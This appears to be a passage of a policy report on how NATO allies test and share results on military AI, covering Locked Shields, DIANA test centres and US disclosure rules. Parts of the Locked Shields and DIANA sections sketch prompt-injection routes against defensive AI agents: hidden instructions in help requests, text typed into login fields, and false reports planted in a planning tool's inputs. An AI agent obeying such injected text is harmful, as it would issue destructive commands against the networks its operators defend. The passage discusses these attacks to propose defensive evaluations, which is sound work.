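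The NATO S&T Journal set the following timetable for the issue:

- authors submit their manuscripts by 16 February 2026;
- reviewers reply by 30 April;
- authors send revised versions by 31 May and final copies by 26 June;
- the issue appears in autumn 2026.

The papers will therefore appear in the open literature about a year after the scientists heard them in McLean. The delay matters little for a paper that proposes a way of measuring robustness, but a paper that reported a weakness in a model would often describe a version that its developer had already replaced.

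The delay also has some benefit, because reviewers can ask for a missing control experiment or point out that an attack which beats a detector in simulation has never been tried outdoors. The governments that ran the trials at Jervis Bay, Cultana and Upavon published no technical account that an outsider could check. When the issue appears, anyone will be able to check its claims, including scientists in Australia and New Zealand, which are outside NATO.

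### Methods, benchmarks and findings

STO procedures favour the exchange of methods at almost every step. Its groups take several years, its symposium papers need clearance, and its members come from countries that trust one another to different degrees. A scientist who wants to contribute without a long security dispute will bring a method or a benchmark on open data. ATLAS also collects methods, along with past cases that are no longer secret.

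Sharing attack methods can still help an ally protect a secret system. If the Netherlands published an attack with its code and a scoring procedure, Canada could run it on a classified detector in its own laboratory. Canada would learn whether the detector was vulnerable to the attack without disclosing the detector or the result. The two governments would not need a new agreement, so this is the easiest way to cooperate on testing a fielded system.

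Sharing an attack for an ally to run on its own detector fails when the ally lacks the staff to run it, or when the published benchmark differs too much from the real task. A pattern that beats an open detector on pictures of civilian cars in daylight may do nothing against a thermal camera at night. If Canada tested a Dutch attack and it failed, Canada might conclude that its detector was safe, when a small change to the attack would have beaten it. The Dutch author would be best able to make that change but isn't allowed to see the detector.

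Canada could go further and report only a score. If the allies had agreed on the pictures, the attacks and the limit ε, Canada could tell the others that its detector kept a robust accuracy of 40% without saying which pictures fooled it. The others would learn how far to rely on Canadian reports of enemy vehicles. But even the score is sensitive, because an enemy who saw it would know that camouflage was worth trying. The allies would probably have to classify the scores and exchange them through the channels for secret documents, not through the journal.

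## AI in the Locked Shields cyber defence exercise

Allies can compare their defences only if they face the same attacks and score the results in the same way. They come close to this every year at Locked Shields, a cyber exercise in which teams from many countries defend the networks of a fictional state against one group of attackers. The organiser is the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, a research and training centre that 39 nations supported in 2024. The scores measure how well people protect networks, and AI has come into the exercise mainly as a tool for those people. Its use as a tool does not show whether anyone there attacks the AI itself.

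### Two days in Berylia

The fictional state, Berylia, has a hostile neighbour called Crimsonia. According to *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025), each blue team looks after more than 140 physical and virtual machines, including office computers, industrial control systems and 5G equipment. Before the attacks start, the team searches its machines for weak settings and fixes them. During the two live days it looks for intruders and removes them, reports what it has seen, and restores damaged machines from backups or with the organisers' help.

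The organisers award points for stopping attacks, reporting them and keeping services available, so a team cannot win by disconnecting everything. The same is true of a defender in CAGE, the TTCP countries' simulated contest.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | more than 40 | 41 | 41 |
| People | about 4,000 | about 4,000 | more than 4,000 |
| Blue teams | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| Attacks on all teams | more than 8,000 | more than 8,000 | about 8,000 |

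The figures come from NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Locked Shields Exercise Showcased the Power of Cooperative Defence* (2024), SecurityWeek's *From 60 to 4,000* (2025) and CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). According to the 2026 figures, each team faced about 500 attacks, or one every six minutes if the attacks ran around the clock. The number of machines is less certain. Seventeen teams with 140 machines each would have had about 2,400 in 2025, but SecurityWeek reports more than 8,000 systems. The organisers may be counting shared machines or individual programs that the smaller figure leaves out.

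In 2026 the teams had from 13 to 21 April to learn their networks before the live days on 22 and 23 April (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *Locked Shields 2026*, 2026). The red team worked from Tallinn and most blue teams from their home countries. Nearly every team mixed several nations. Ukraine played with Romania and Moldova (Rozouvan, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, 2026), and NATO staff joined Norway and Iceland. American airmen from Maryland and Virginia worked with Estonians and Finns (DVIDS, *Maryland cyber personnel strengthen collective defense during NATO Exercise Locked Shields 26*, 2026). A joint team from Latvia and Singapore was among the three highest scorers (Kovacs, *Locked Shields 2026*, 2026). Members of a mixed team see each other's tools and habits, so allies probably exchange many methods here without any formal agreement.

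A high score in Locked Shields does not show how ready a country is, Dan Ungureanu, who directed the exercise in 2025 and 2026, told SecurityWeek. He said this is because teams change their members and goals every year and the exercise takes little account of national infrastructure. An ally deciding whether to trust Poland's cyber defences would therefore learn little from Poland's place in the ranking.

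### The plan for a team without people

*Towards an AI-powered Player in Cyber Defence Exercises* (Meier, Lavrenovs and colleagues, 2021) proposes a five-part system that would play as a blue team, detecting and stopping attacks without human help. The paper uses Locked Shields as its test case. For example, the system might have to respond when a server in Berylia's power grid starts sending data to an unfamiliar address while an engineer complains that her screen has frozen.

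| Part | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Collect network traffic, event logs, device credentials and requests for help | Record the odd connection and the engineer's complaint |
| Situational awareness database | Stores everything the sensors collect | Holds both records under the same server |
| AI engine | Applies trained models and adds their conclusions to the database | Rates the connection as probable remote control by an intruder |
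| Control logic | Chooses an action according to what the database contains | Decides to block the address and restart the server |
| Actuators | Carry out the action | Change a firewall rule, restart the server and reply to the engineer |

In 2021, the weak point was handling ordinary language. A model trained on traffic records could rate a connection, but it could do little with a message such as "my screen froze after I opened the invoice". Meier and colleagues published their plan before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Dijk and colleagues revised it for language models four years after it was published. In the revised plan, language models mainly replace the AI engine, but they also let the system read messier input and write its own commands.

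This helps, for example, with analysing event logs. Every program on a network records what it does in short lines, using its own format. To analyse millions of these lines, software first has to work out which words are fixed and which vary. Two lines recording that "charlie" and "oscar" logged in from different addresses describe the same type of event with different details. Older methods need many examples to find the pattern, whereas some language models can infer it from a few, although they are slower and need more computing power. Several systems that use language models also send the logs to a commercial model over the internet. LLM-TD, which one of the paper's authors helped to develop, runs the model locally so that security logs stay on site.

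Dijk and colleagues would start with four jobs:

- turning requests for help into technical instructions;
- writing reports that people can read;
- finding and correcting bad settings;
- combining logs and traffic records to spot patterns.

The first and third of these end in commands that change a live machine. Language models sometimes invent things, and Dijk and colleagues point out that a fully automatic team has nobody to notice. A model that made up the name of a harmless-looking file and deleted the wrong one could take down one of its own team's services, even without an attack from Crimsonia.

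Dijk and colleagues also admit that they have no good way to measure progress. Locked Shields takes place once a year, so a developer who changes the software in May has to wait until the following spring to test it under the same pressure. They propose an environment in which automated attackers replay scenarios several times a year, without a human red team. CAGE already provides repeatable tests, but in a simplified simulation, and they want something much closer to the real software and traffic of Locked Shields.

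### The data from the 2024 rehearsal

A few weeks before the main event, CCDCOE holds a full rehearsal called the Partners' Run. Researchers recorded the 2024 rehearsal and published the data online as *Locked Shields Partners Run 24 (LSPR24)* (Dijk, Meier and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains over 400 GB of captured traffic and more than 6 million log entries. The traffic covers 31.6 hours and some 13,000 network addresses, 372 of which belonged to the red team. The researchers labelled which connections were attacks, so others can train and test attack detectors on the data.

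*LSPR23* (Dijk, Halisdemir and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar recording from the previous year, which the same team published. The newer recording has better labels for "stepping-stone" attacks, in which an intruder uses one captured machine inside the network to reach the next. It also covers Cobalt Strike, a common attack program that the earlier signatures partly missed.

The recording shows why defenders want better tools. Harmless traffic ran at about a million connections an hour, and Suricata, a widely used conventional detector, raised many alarms at times when no attack was under way. Even a small error rate causes trouble at that volume. Say that 1,000 of a million connections in an hour are hostile, and that a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are genuine is then

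950 / (950 + 4,995) ≈ 16%

An analyst would discard five false alarms for every genuine one. If a better model detected the same number of attacks but raised a tenth as many false alarms, about two in three alarms would be genuine.

A model that scores well on these recordings may still perform poorly on a real network. Dijk and colleagues note that real intruders are subtler than exercise attackers and use a wider range of methods. An opponent could also use the recordings to train a substitute for an allied detector, then adjust the timing and size of their traffic to evade both. The opponent would have less freedom than someone painting a truck to disguise it, because the altered connection still has to work.

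### What AI did in 2026

The best account of AI in use is by Pihelgas (2026), a co-author of the CyCon paper, on the website of the software company Dynatrace. He played with the joint AI Research Team in the rehearsal on 25 and 26 March 2026, in which 16 teams from universities, industry and defence organisations took part. The AI Research Team's members come from CCDCOE, the Netherlands Defence Academy and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. The team explored whether AI agents could sort large numbers of alerts, add background to them, and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt a service.

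In one of the team's experiments, several machines had the same weakness, and the agent on each machine found it separately, at a slightly different stage. Pihelgas concluded that the agents would have found it across the network much faster if they had shared their findings. Governments that withhold findings from each other have a similar problem. But sharing among agents also gives an attacker more to gain from deceiving one of them, because the others will act on its reports. The Five Eyes agencies listed faults that spread between agents in this way as one of their five categories of risk.

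Pihelgas gave no score for the research team and no count of correct and incorrect alerts. The University of Tartu (2026) announced that its joint team with the Estonian Defence League had won the rehearsal for the second year running, but did not say how much AI either side used.

The main event gives some support to his remark that blocking an attacker's address works less well than it used to. Attackers can now rent cloud machines, use them for a few minutes and move on. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, hosted more than half of the exercise's virtual machines. It reports that the red team ran its control traffic through more than 100 deployments of Amazon's content delivery service (AWS, 2026). Blocking all of that service's addresses could also cut off legitimate websites.

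The Estonian site am.ee's *Algas maailma suurim kübermäng Locked Shields, kus kaalul on riikide ellujäämine* (2026) described AI tools that helped attackers find weaknesses and defenders spot anomalies at the main event in April. NATO's cyber staff used the exercise to try out new tools, including AI, according to NCIA's *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026). When Rozouvan asked about lessons, a CCDCOE representative called language models "a massive force multiplier" for both attack and defence, one that had not existed in that form a year earlier. CCDCOE has not published a comparison of teams that used language models heavily with teams that didn't, which would show how large the effect was and which side gained more.

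Companies have been more specific about their own products. Alias Robotics' *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026) claims that the firm's model made analysis five to ten times faster, shortened forensic tasks from 2–4 hours to 15–30 minutes, and helped restore a fully compromised cloud system in 14 minutes. The firm says the model supported more than 60 analysts at once on machines inside the team's own perimeter. It does not name the team, give its rank or explain how it timed the analysts who worked without the model. It also does not report how many of the model's answers were right, which matters more than speed if a wrong answer sends the team to clean the wrong server. The figures may be accurate, but so far they come only from the company selling the model.

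In a 2026 college cyber defence contest not run by NATO, Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 AI agents against ten teams of eight students. The agents finished seventh out of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). The two people who attacked the AI team also used agents, which they controlled closely. One contest is a small sample, but the result suggests that an automated blue team could already have performed respectably in 2026 without challenging the best human teams. Ungureanu had spoken in 2025 of coming "one step closer to a fully automated Blue Team". CCDCOE has not announced that one has competed for a place in the main ranking.

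### Has the red team attacked a model?

As with the vehicles at Cultana, an attack on a network that contains AI is not necessarily an attack on the AI. For example, a red team could steal a password and switch off the computer running a target detector, but the same attack could work on a computer running ordinary software.

The network map for the 2024 Locked Shields rehearsal includes "AI surveillance" alongside 5G, satellite communication, air defence and border security. This is the only hint in the public descriptions of the exercise that the defended systems included an AI model. Dijk and colleagues do not say whether the label referred to a working model or whether anyone tried to fool it. For 2026, CCDCOE and NATO listed the defended systems as power grids, 5G networks, satellite management, air defence, battle management, electronic voting, and ordinary Windows and Linux machines.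 Any of the military systems could have contained a model, but none of the descriptions mentions one.

In the other references, AI is in the background of the exercise. In 2024 the communications specialists in each team practised on an AI-based simulator of the information environment, and in 2025 the organisers added what SecurityWeek calls "AI-driven narratives". According to CCDCOE's announcement for 2026, industry partners help to integrate AI "across key components of the exercise", but that phrase is too vague to show how AI is used.

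There is no public record of the Locked Shields red team attacking an AI model. This is fairly good evidence that it hasn't done so, because CCDCOE publicises new features of the exercise, as it did with the election system in 2026, and would probably have publicised an attack on a defended AI. Attackers may still have misled a blue team's AI assistant incidentally, without any announcement.

Dijk and colleagues see promise in letting a language model operate network devices directly, writing, checking and running commands with little or no supervision, but they warn of "the risk of an attacker manipulating the LLM to issue malicious commands". This would be a form of prompt injection, and attackers would have convenient ways to deliver it on a Locked Shields network.

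The simplest way to slip the assistant a malicious instruction is through a request for help. An attacker who has taken over an employee's account could report a broken printer and add a line telling the assistant to open a port in the firewall "so that support can connect". An attacker can also use the event log without breaking into anything. Many programs record the user name typed at login even when the login fails, so he can type a sentence of his choice there. A language model that reads the log to find intruders will also read that sentence.

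Dijk and colleagues suggest that the model should check each command against known good practice or policy before running it. This check would probably stop a command to open the firewall to everyone. It would be less effective against a command that is legitimate in other circumstances, such as restarting the power-grid server, which an attacker could trigger repeatedly until Berylia lost power.

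The organisers may have a practical reason for leaving such attacks out. Teams choose their own tools, so an attack on AI assistants would affect only the teams that had one, and the scores would no longer be comparable. Giving every team the same assistant would solve this. The red team could send each assistant 200 requests for help, 20 of them with a hidden instruction. The organisers could then count how many of the 20 produced a harmful command and how many of the other 180 the assistant refused. They would need both numbers, because an assistant that refused every request would produce no harmful commands but would be useless. CCDCOE added an election system to the exercise in 2026, so adding an assistant seems feasible.

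### Why Berylia's data can be public

The Dutch and Swiss defence institutions whose researchers released the recording would be very unlikely to release one from their own ministries. A recording of a real network contains its addresses, software versions and user accounts, and can show how long an intruder went unnoticed, all of which an enemy could use the next day. Berylia's machines are of no value to an intruder by the time anyone downloads the data. The organisers built them for the exercise, and the red team planted some of their weaknesses as hidden back doors.

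It probably also helped that the recording came from the rehearsal, where universities and companies fill many of the places, so the data do not show how a national team performed in the main event. Publishing still carries some risk because the fictional country, Berylia, runs real commercial software. A previously unknown flaw in a Windows server there would be just as dangerous in real networks, and the researchers would have to remove it from the data or warn the manufacturer before publishing.

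Allies could use the same method for AI. CCDCOE could train a vehicle detector for the border guard of Berylia, a fictional country, let the red team attack it, and publish the pictures, attacks and results. Scientists in Australia or New Zealand could then test their own defences against the attacks without joining a NATO group. But a fictional owner protects a model less than it protects a server, because attacks developed on one model can also work on others. The organisers would therefore have to start from an open model that no ally uses in service.

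### Crossed Swords and Cyber Coalition

CCDCOE also runs Crossed Swords, a smaller exercise that includes offensive operations. It had 240 participants from around 40 nations in 2025, according to Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (2025). *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025) describes how the directors tried out AI for planning that year. Participants planned an operation without AI and then with it, using openly available language models on a server the organisers ran. All the material was unclassified.

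Dall and Hladky report that the models produced in seconds what would have taken people several hours, but that someone with expertise still had to check the output for errors and gaps. The order of the trial favoured the AI, because the planners had already worked through the scenario once before using it. Having half of them start with AI and half without would have reduced this bias. Dall and Hladky fairly describe the trial as "initial experimentation".

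More than 250 people from over 40 countries took part in the 2026 exercise, held from 2 to 6 November, according to *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026). *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* (Yeni Şafak, 2026) reports, based on a statement by OpenAI, that participants in a new training stream built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations. They used Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving its cyber tools to trusted defenders. The statement stressed human oversight. The evaluations may have included attacks on one another's agents, but neither OpenAI nor CCDCOE has published them.

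Such attacks are now needed outside exercises too. DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026) reported in December, in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*, that NATO is using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. An assistant that reads NATO's software and logs will also read anything an intruder has written there.

Cyber Coalition is a separate exercise that NATO's Allied Command Transformation runs on the same Estonian cyber range, CR14. It trains countries to coordinate with each other, and its organisers have occasionally tried AI. *NÚKIB*, a Czech press release on ParlamentníListy.cz, mentions a 2022 experiment with AI against cyber threats. In 2025 NATO tried a chatbot to help commanders read the situation and to suggest responses, according to natoaktual.cz. But in December 2026 Alan Sewell, a lead planner, told The Irish Times (*There is real pressure*,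 2026), "At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise". The newspaper attributes the planners' caution to security and ethical concerns.

One scenario that year came close to adversarial testing of AI. *Guerre hybride* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that malware NCIA had written for the exercise compromised a counter-drone system. The newspaper describes an attack on the system's software, though, not an attempt to fool the machine learning that some of these systems use to recognise drones.

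The 2026 teams also defended digital versions of their own countries, whereas earlier teams had defended an imaginary ally, Berylia. Ireland brought in 18 people from its electricity company, ESB, and chose to practise defending its energy sector. Using their own countries gives teams better training, but a full recording of the Irish network under attack would be much harder to publish than one of Berylia's, because some of the same weak points may exist in Ireland's real systems.

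In November 2026 Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, spoke of the need to withstand disruption to AI-enabled capabilities, according to *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Allies can practise this at CR14, which holds NATO accreditation up to NATO Secret, according to *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025* (Fiorenza, 2025). A country could therefore, in principle, bring a real model that it would never show in public and let its allies attack it.

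## NATO DIANA test centres and access to AI test facilities

Start-ups can use CR14 too. Goldilock, a British company, tested a product there that cuts off parts of a network to stop a cyber attack, according to Dataconomy's *NATO DIANA program brings startups into the future of defense* (2025). It got access through the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO body that funds small companies whose technology could be useful to armed forces and gives them access to test centres in allied countries. The centres mainly offer to measure how well a product works, and a company that wants somebody to attack its AI apparently has to arrange that itself.

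### Members, money and entry

NATO's leaders agreed to create DIANA in 2021, according to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025). All 32 allies belong to it, and each has a representative on its board. They share its costs in the same proportions as NATO's common budgets. NATO's auditors put DIANA's spending at €24.5 million in 2024, up from €9.4 million in 2023, in their *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025). At the end of 2024 the allies still owed about €7.4 million in contributions for those two years. The NATO Innovation Fund, a separate €1 billion venture capital fund, may also invest in DIANA's companies. Only 24 allies take part in the fund, not including the United States, Canada and France.

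NATO DIANA's *FAQ* limits applications to companies that have their main place of business in a NATO country and are majority-owned and controlled by citizens of NATO countries. An Australian drone maker therefore cannot apply, even though Australian scientists attacked British and American vehicles in tests at Cultana.

DIANA publishes military problems as "challenges", and companies propose solutions. For the 2026 programme it received 3,680 proposals and chose 150 companies from 24 countries (NATO DIANA, 2025). Each company signs a framework agreement, receives €100,000 and spends six months in training. The most promising can get up to €300,000 more, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator (DIANA) 2027 cohort*.

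Companies have to compete for extra money to pay a test centre's fees. The agreement lists the tests, and DIANA pays in advance. Within 30 days of finishing, the company must report to DIANA on the tests and how it used the money. If the centre does not confirm that the tests took place, DIANA can demand repayment.

In 2024 DIANA awarded about €1 million for testing, or about €13,500 for each of that year's 74 first-phase grants if spread evenly. If a range charged €3,000 a day and a company could fly its drone past a disguised truck ten times a day, €13,500 would buy four days, or 40 flights. Even if the detector found the truck every time, the company could be 95% confident only that the detector misses it less than about 7% of the time. Testing a second disguise as thoroughly would take another 40 flights.

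### What the centres can do

In December 2025, NATO reported that the DIANA network had more than 200 test centres across the 32 member countries, plus 16 accelerator sites, which run the training (NATO, 2025). Six months earlier it had counted over 180 test centres and more than 20 accelerator sites. The figures are imprecise, because DIANA's home page also uses "more than 200" for both kinds of site together. Canada has 16 test centres, according to Trident Newspaper's *Canada advances defence innovation through NATO DIANA*. DIANA's board has approved a budget that includes five new test centres in Romania, according to Romania Insider's *Romania strengthens position in NATO's innovation network*.

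The centres are in existing universities and research institutes, which apply to join through their defence ministries. A government can therefore choose which laboratories to offer and keep its most secret ranges out of the network.

NATO DIANA's *Updated DIANA footprint* (2023) lists AI and autonomy among the fields covered in Belgium and Portugal. Some of the centres most relevant to AI are listed below. The Belgian entry is from NATO's *DIANA Network*, the Luxembourg entries from Invest in Luxembourg, the Canadian entry from Army Recognition's *NATO accelerator and two test centres to be established in Finland*, and the Romanian entry from Politehnica Bucharest's *Test Center*.

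| Centre | Country | Field or services |
|---|---|---|
| CR14 | Estonia | Cyber range |
| Politehnica Bucharest | Romania | Driving simulator, data sets, tools for explaining a model's decisions, computing power |
| Area X.O | Canada | Smart mobility, autonomy and connectivity |
| SnT, at the University of Luxembourg, and the Luxembourg House of Cybersecurity | Luxembourg | Security, reliability and trust in computer systems |
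| Cyberwal and TRAIL | Belgium | Cyber security and AI |

Politehnica Bucharest's simulator uses imitation learning, in which a model learns to drive by copying recorded human drivers. A red team could use such a simulator to try the kind of slow navigation spoofing that might have misled a vehicle at Cultana, and record how far the vehicle drove before the software noticed. Testers could repeat the test thousands of times without a transmitter or permission to interfere with radio signals. They could also use the university's explanation tools to find which parts of an image most influence a model, and so where to place a misleading pattern. The university does not list attacks among its services, so a company would probably have to bring its own red team.

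CR14 is a better place to attack an AI agent that works on a computer network, because testers there could try prompt injection on the agent without endangering a real network. Goldilock's product was not AI, so its visit does not show that CR14 has offered this kind of test to a DIANA company.

The clearest example of a site for outdoor jamming tests is the Sēlija training area in Latvia, where companies from NATO countries and Ukraine tested drones and counter-drone defences in March 2026. The range can support open-air electronic warfare tests, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO starts first testing campaign of drone interception technologies* (2026). But Sēlija belongs to a different NATO scheme, a pilot group of five "Innovation Ranges" that also includes a cyber range in Estonia. A start-up that wants to test a drone's target detector against both jamming and camouflage may therefore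 have to deal with more than one NATO programme.

### Performance tests and attacks

NATO DIANA's *Test Centres* describes help for companies to "evaluate performance", try their products under different conditions and collect feedback from users, but does not mention red-teaming. A company could probably still propose an attack as one of its tests, because the funding rules that NATO's auditors quote refer broadly to testing, evaluation, verification and validation. However, DIANA does not appear to make adversarial testing a condition of funding.

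DIANA's challenges give companies some reason to test their products against enemy attack. For the 2027 programme, DIANA wants communications and navigation that keep working when an enemy jams them, and counter-drone defences that can withstand electronic warfare, cyber attacks and lasers. These threats closely match the attacks Australia made on the vehicles at Cultana. The examples Innovate UK Business Connect gives also include software for classifying small drones. None of the examples concerns an enemy who changes a drone's shape or markings to fool that software, so a company could meet the challenge as described and still sell a classifier that is easy to deceive.

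### An AI challenge in 2026

DIANA ran a separate AI challenge in 2026, Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters. It sought software that would help officers plan and run operations and work alongside platforms such as Maven Smart System NATO, which the alliance demonstrated at CWIX. Products had to be at technology readiness level 7 or above, which roughly means that a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Applications closed on 5 May.

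According to NATO DIANA's *Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters*, evaluators read a short proposal, then a long one, and then questioned the remaining applicants by video. The published criteria included innovation, technical maturity, military relevance, commercial prospects and how easily the software would fit into NATO's systems, but not resistance to attack.

DIANA chose ten companies, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO taps AI firms to revolutionise decision-making for military operations*. They include Hadean, Onebrief, Picogrid and Decent Cybersecurity. Each received €100,000, which also had to cover a contract with a cloud provider. In the first two months the companies were to hold workshops with NATO commands, find out what work NATO accreditation required, and present their ideas online. They then had until the sixth month to connect their software to a cloud environment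 that imitates NATO's platforms and show it to Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts NATO's operations. They did not attend an accelerator site, and DIANA's description of the programme does not include a test centre.

The accreditation work probably covers ordinary network security, but it may not show whether the AI can be misled by what it reads. Suppose a planning tool reads 500 reports and recommends a route for a supply convoy. A red team could add one false report that a destroyed bridge is intact, or hide an instruction to prefer that road. It could then run the tool 50 times with the planted report and 50 times without it, and count how often the tool sent the convoy to the bridge in each case. The cloud environment would be a good place to do this because no real convoy depends on it.

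The companies were due to give their demonstrations by December 2026. NATO does not appear to have published the results or named a contract winner. The demonstrations matter because a successful company can receive contracts for prototypes and production without further competition. A buyer could still test the software before using it, but by then it would already have chosen a supplier, possibly without knowing how the software behaves under attack.

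### What NATO's auditors found

NATO's auditors gave DIANA's 2024 accounts a clean opinion but criticised how it managed its grants. DIANA paid the companies in advance without asking for financial reports, and the grant agreements had no audit clause. Companies that received testing money were supposed to prove they had paid for the tests, but they sent DIANA invoices they had written themselves, for exactly the amounts in their agreements. None supplied an invoice from a test centre or proof of payment.

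DIANA replied that it had accepted these invoices as long as it also received and accepted a test report showing that the tests had taken place. It agreed to the auditors' recommendation that companies support their claims with evidence from the test centres. It also promised more financial reporting but rejected paying the first €100,000 in instalments, because companies use most of that money to take part in the training.

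This was a financial audit, so the auditors did not assess the quality of the tests. Their criticism still matters to a buyer because, if a company writes both the invoice and the test report, DIANA may have nothing from the laboratory to confirm what happened there. An invoice from the centre would at least show which test the company had bought and when.

The auditors also found that temporary staff had voted, against DIANA's own rules, on recruitment panels that led to 14 appointments. DIANA said it had relied on temporary staff because almost nobody else worked there when it started, and that the practice had ended before 2025, but the auditors kept their finding.

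### Who sees a start-up's test results

Companies keep all rights to their intellectual property, and NATO DIANA promises that neither it nor anyone else in the programme will claim any. Under this arrangement, companies probably keep their test data too, although the FAQ does not mention it specifically. In AFCEA's *Protecting NATO's Technology Acceleration*, Jeffrey Singleton, the American member of the board, describes DIANA as essentially a matchmaker.

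DIANA receives the reports on tests it has paid for, but it has not said whether it passes them to the 32 governments on its board. Its published confidentiality promise covers proposals, which only the evaluators may read. A Polish official who wanted to know how a Canadian start-up's detector had performed would therefore probably have to ask the start-up. By contrast, TTCP's rules normally require scientists in a joint trial to share their findings with every participating country.

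Through the Rapid Adoption Service, allied governments can give companies in DIANA's programme contracts for research, prototypes or production without a long competition. NATO DIANA's *Press & Media* lists the first research contract under the service, between Canada's DRDC and the company HonuWorx. Before signing, governments that buy AI this way could insist on seeing the test report and a record of every attack that testers tried, including the ones that worked. They would then have to decide whether to rely on a foreign laboratory's work.

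A start-up has little reason to publish a failure voluntarily. It is competing with its cohort for the second phase, which only 10 of the first 44 companies reached, and investors and civilian customers may read what it publishes. Publishing a flaw that is hard to fix would also help an enemy. The accounts companies do publish tend to be favourable. In WiredGov's *A UK Perspective on NATO DIANA's Mission Track Programme*, for example, JET Connectivity credits a visit to a Finnish 5G and 6G test centre with speeding up its product development. That may well be true, but a company whose product had failed there would be unlikely to write about it.

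James Appathurai, then head of DIANA, told DSEI, which runs a defence trade fair, that he wanted DIANA's brand to be "highly visible, and rock solid, based on solid results". DIANA could still collect reports of failures and publish them without names, as MITRE proposed for NATO. With 150 companies in its 2026 programme, it could hide the source of a report more easily than a small group of armies could.

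DIANA's agreement with Ukraine could eventually give buyers more direct access to test results. The agreement, signed on 29 October 2026, is DIANA's first with a partner country, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO and Ukraine deepen tech ties, citing lessons from wartime innovation* (2026). LB.ua's *Україна та НАТО підписали перший меморандум про співпрацю у сфері оборонних інновацій* (2026), citing Ukraine's defence ministry, describes a planned catalogue of drones, electronic warfare equipment, radars and ground robots. The catalogue would include test results, and officials would use it to decide what to buy and develop. The two sides also plan to coordinate it with the catalogues of NATO countries.

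The Brussels Times' account, based on NATO's announcement, mentions help with testing but no catalogue, so the plan may be at an early stage. The catalogue's usefulness to buyers will depend on what its entries include. A buyer who reads that a drone found 90% of its targets also needs to know whether anyone was jamming it or hiding the targets.

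## Who may read a red-team report

Companies in DIANA's programme mostly decide who sees their test results, while scientists in a government laboratory have much less say. If an American red team finds a pattern that hides drones from an air-defence system, other officials must approve every foreign reader of its report, using rules that predate military AI. Those rules affect many countries, since the United States supplies military equipment and services to more than 100 governments and international organisations, according to GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026).

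### Markings

American officials classify military information as CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, which determines the security clearance a reader needs. Other markings show whether a cleared foreigner may read it. NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") bars anyone from giving the information to a foreign government or coalition partner without approval from a disclosure official. REL TO ("releasable to") lists the countries that may have it. An officer can discuss a page marked "REL TO USA, AUS, GBR" with a cleared British colleague who needs the information, but not with a Canadian.

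NOFORN is one of the American intelligence agencies' markings, which protect "sources, methods, and activities", according to *Classification Management and Control Markings System*, a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence. A laboratory's report on a detector might therefore not carry the marking. If the report is classified, it still needs a disclosure decision before it goes abroad, as all classified military information does.

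A third marking, ORCON, can restrict even American readers. They have to ask the agency that produced the information before they pass it on or copy extracts into their own documents. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) gives the marking's full name as "Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator".

Officials mark each paragraph separately, so one NOFORN paragraph need not prevent the rest of a report from being shared with allies. But someone has to find and remove that paragraph, and an author in a hurry may mark the whole report to match its most sensitive part. Department of Defense policy is to use restrictive markings "only where clearly warranted".

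### How the United States decides

The rules for giving classified military information to foreign governments come from the National Disclosure Policy, known as NDP-1. Disclosure officers treat it as "holy writ", according to the Marine Corps Association's *Foreign Disclosure*. Only officials who need NDP-1 can read it, but the public can read the directive that implements it, the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992). GAO still listed the directive among the governing authorities in June 2026.

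Under the directive, an official can approve a disclosure only for the part of the Department that produced the information. An Army official cannot release a Navy finding. The official must also be satisfied that:

1. the disclosure fits American policy towards the country receiving the information;
2. it would not put American military technology or operations at unreasonable risk if it leaked;
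3. the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does;
4. the United States will gain at least as much as it gives away;
5. the disclosure contains only what its purpose requires.

Each country also has a ceiling for each of eight categories of information. Equipment in production or service is in one category, and applied research and development is in another. A weakness in a prototype detector could therefore fall under a different ceiling once the detector enters service, even if the technical details have not changed. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense, or a committee representing several departments, can grant an exception to a ceiling. The ceilings are in an annex to NDP-1 that outsiders can't read.

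The recipient must then agree to use the information only for the agreed purpose and to report any leak promptly. It must not reveal the information to a third country, or even acknowledge having it, without written permission from the American agency that produced it. If Britain received an American report on a detector that Germany also used, it would need that permission even to tell Germany that the report existed. Similarly, American officials may not pass on a foreign government's classified information without that government's written consent, or jointly produced information unless all parties agree.

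Two further rules make it harder for an ally to ask for a report. Officials may not promise or imply that classified information will be available before its release is approved, so an American scientist at a TTCP meeting should not hint that a report is coming. When officials release a document, they should also, where practical, remove references to other documents that the recipient cannot have. Australia might therefore receive a paper on a detector without the footnote citing the red-team report, and not learn that there was a report to request.

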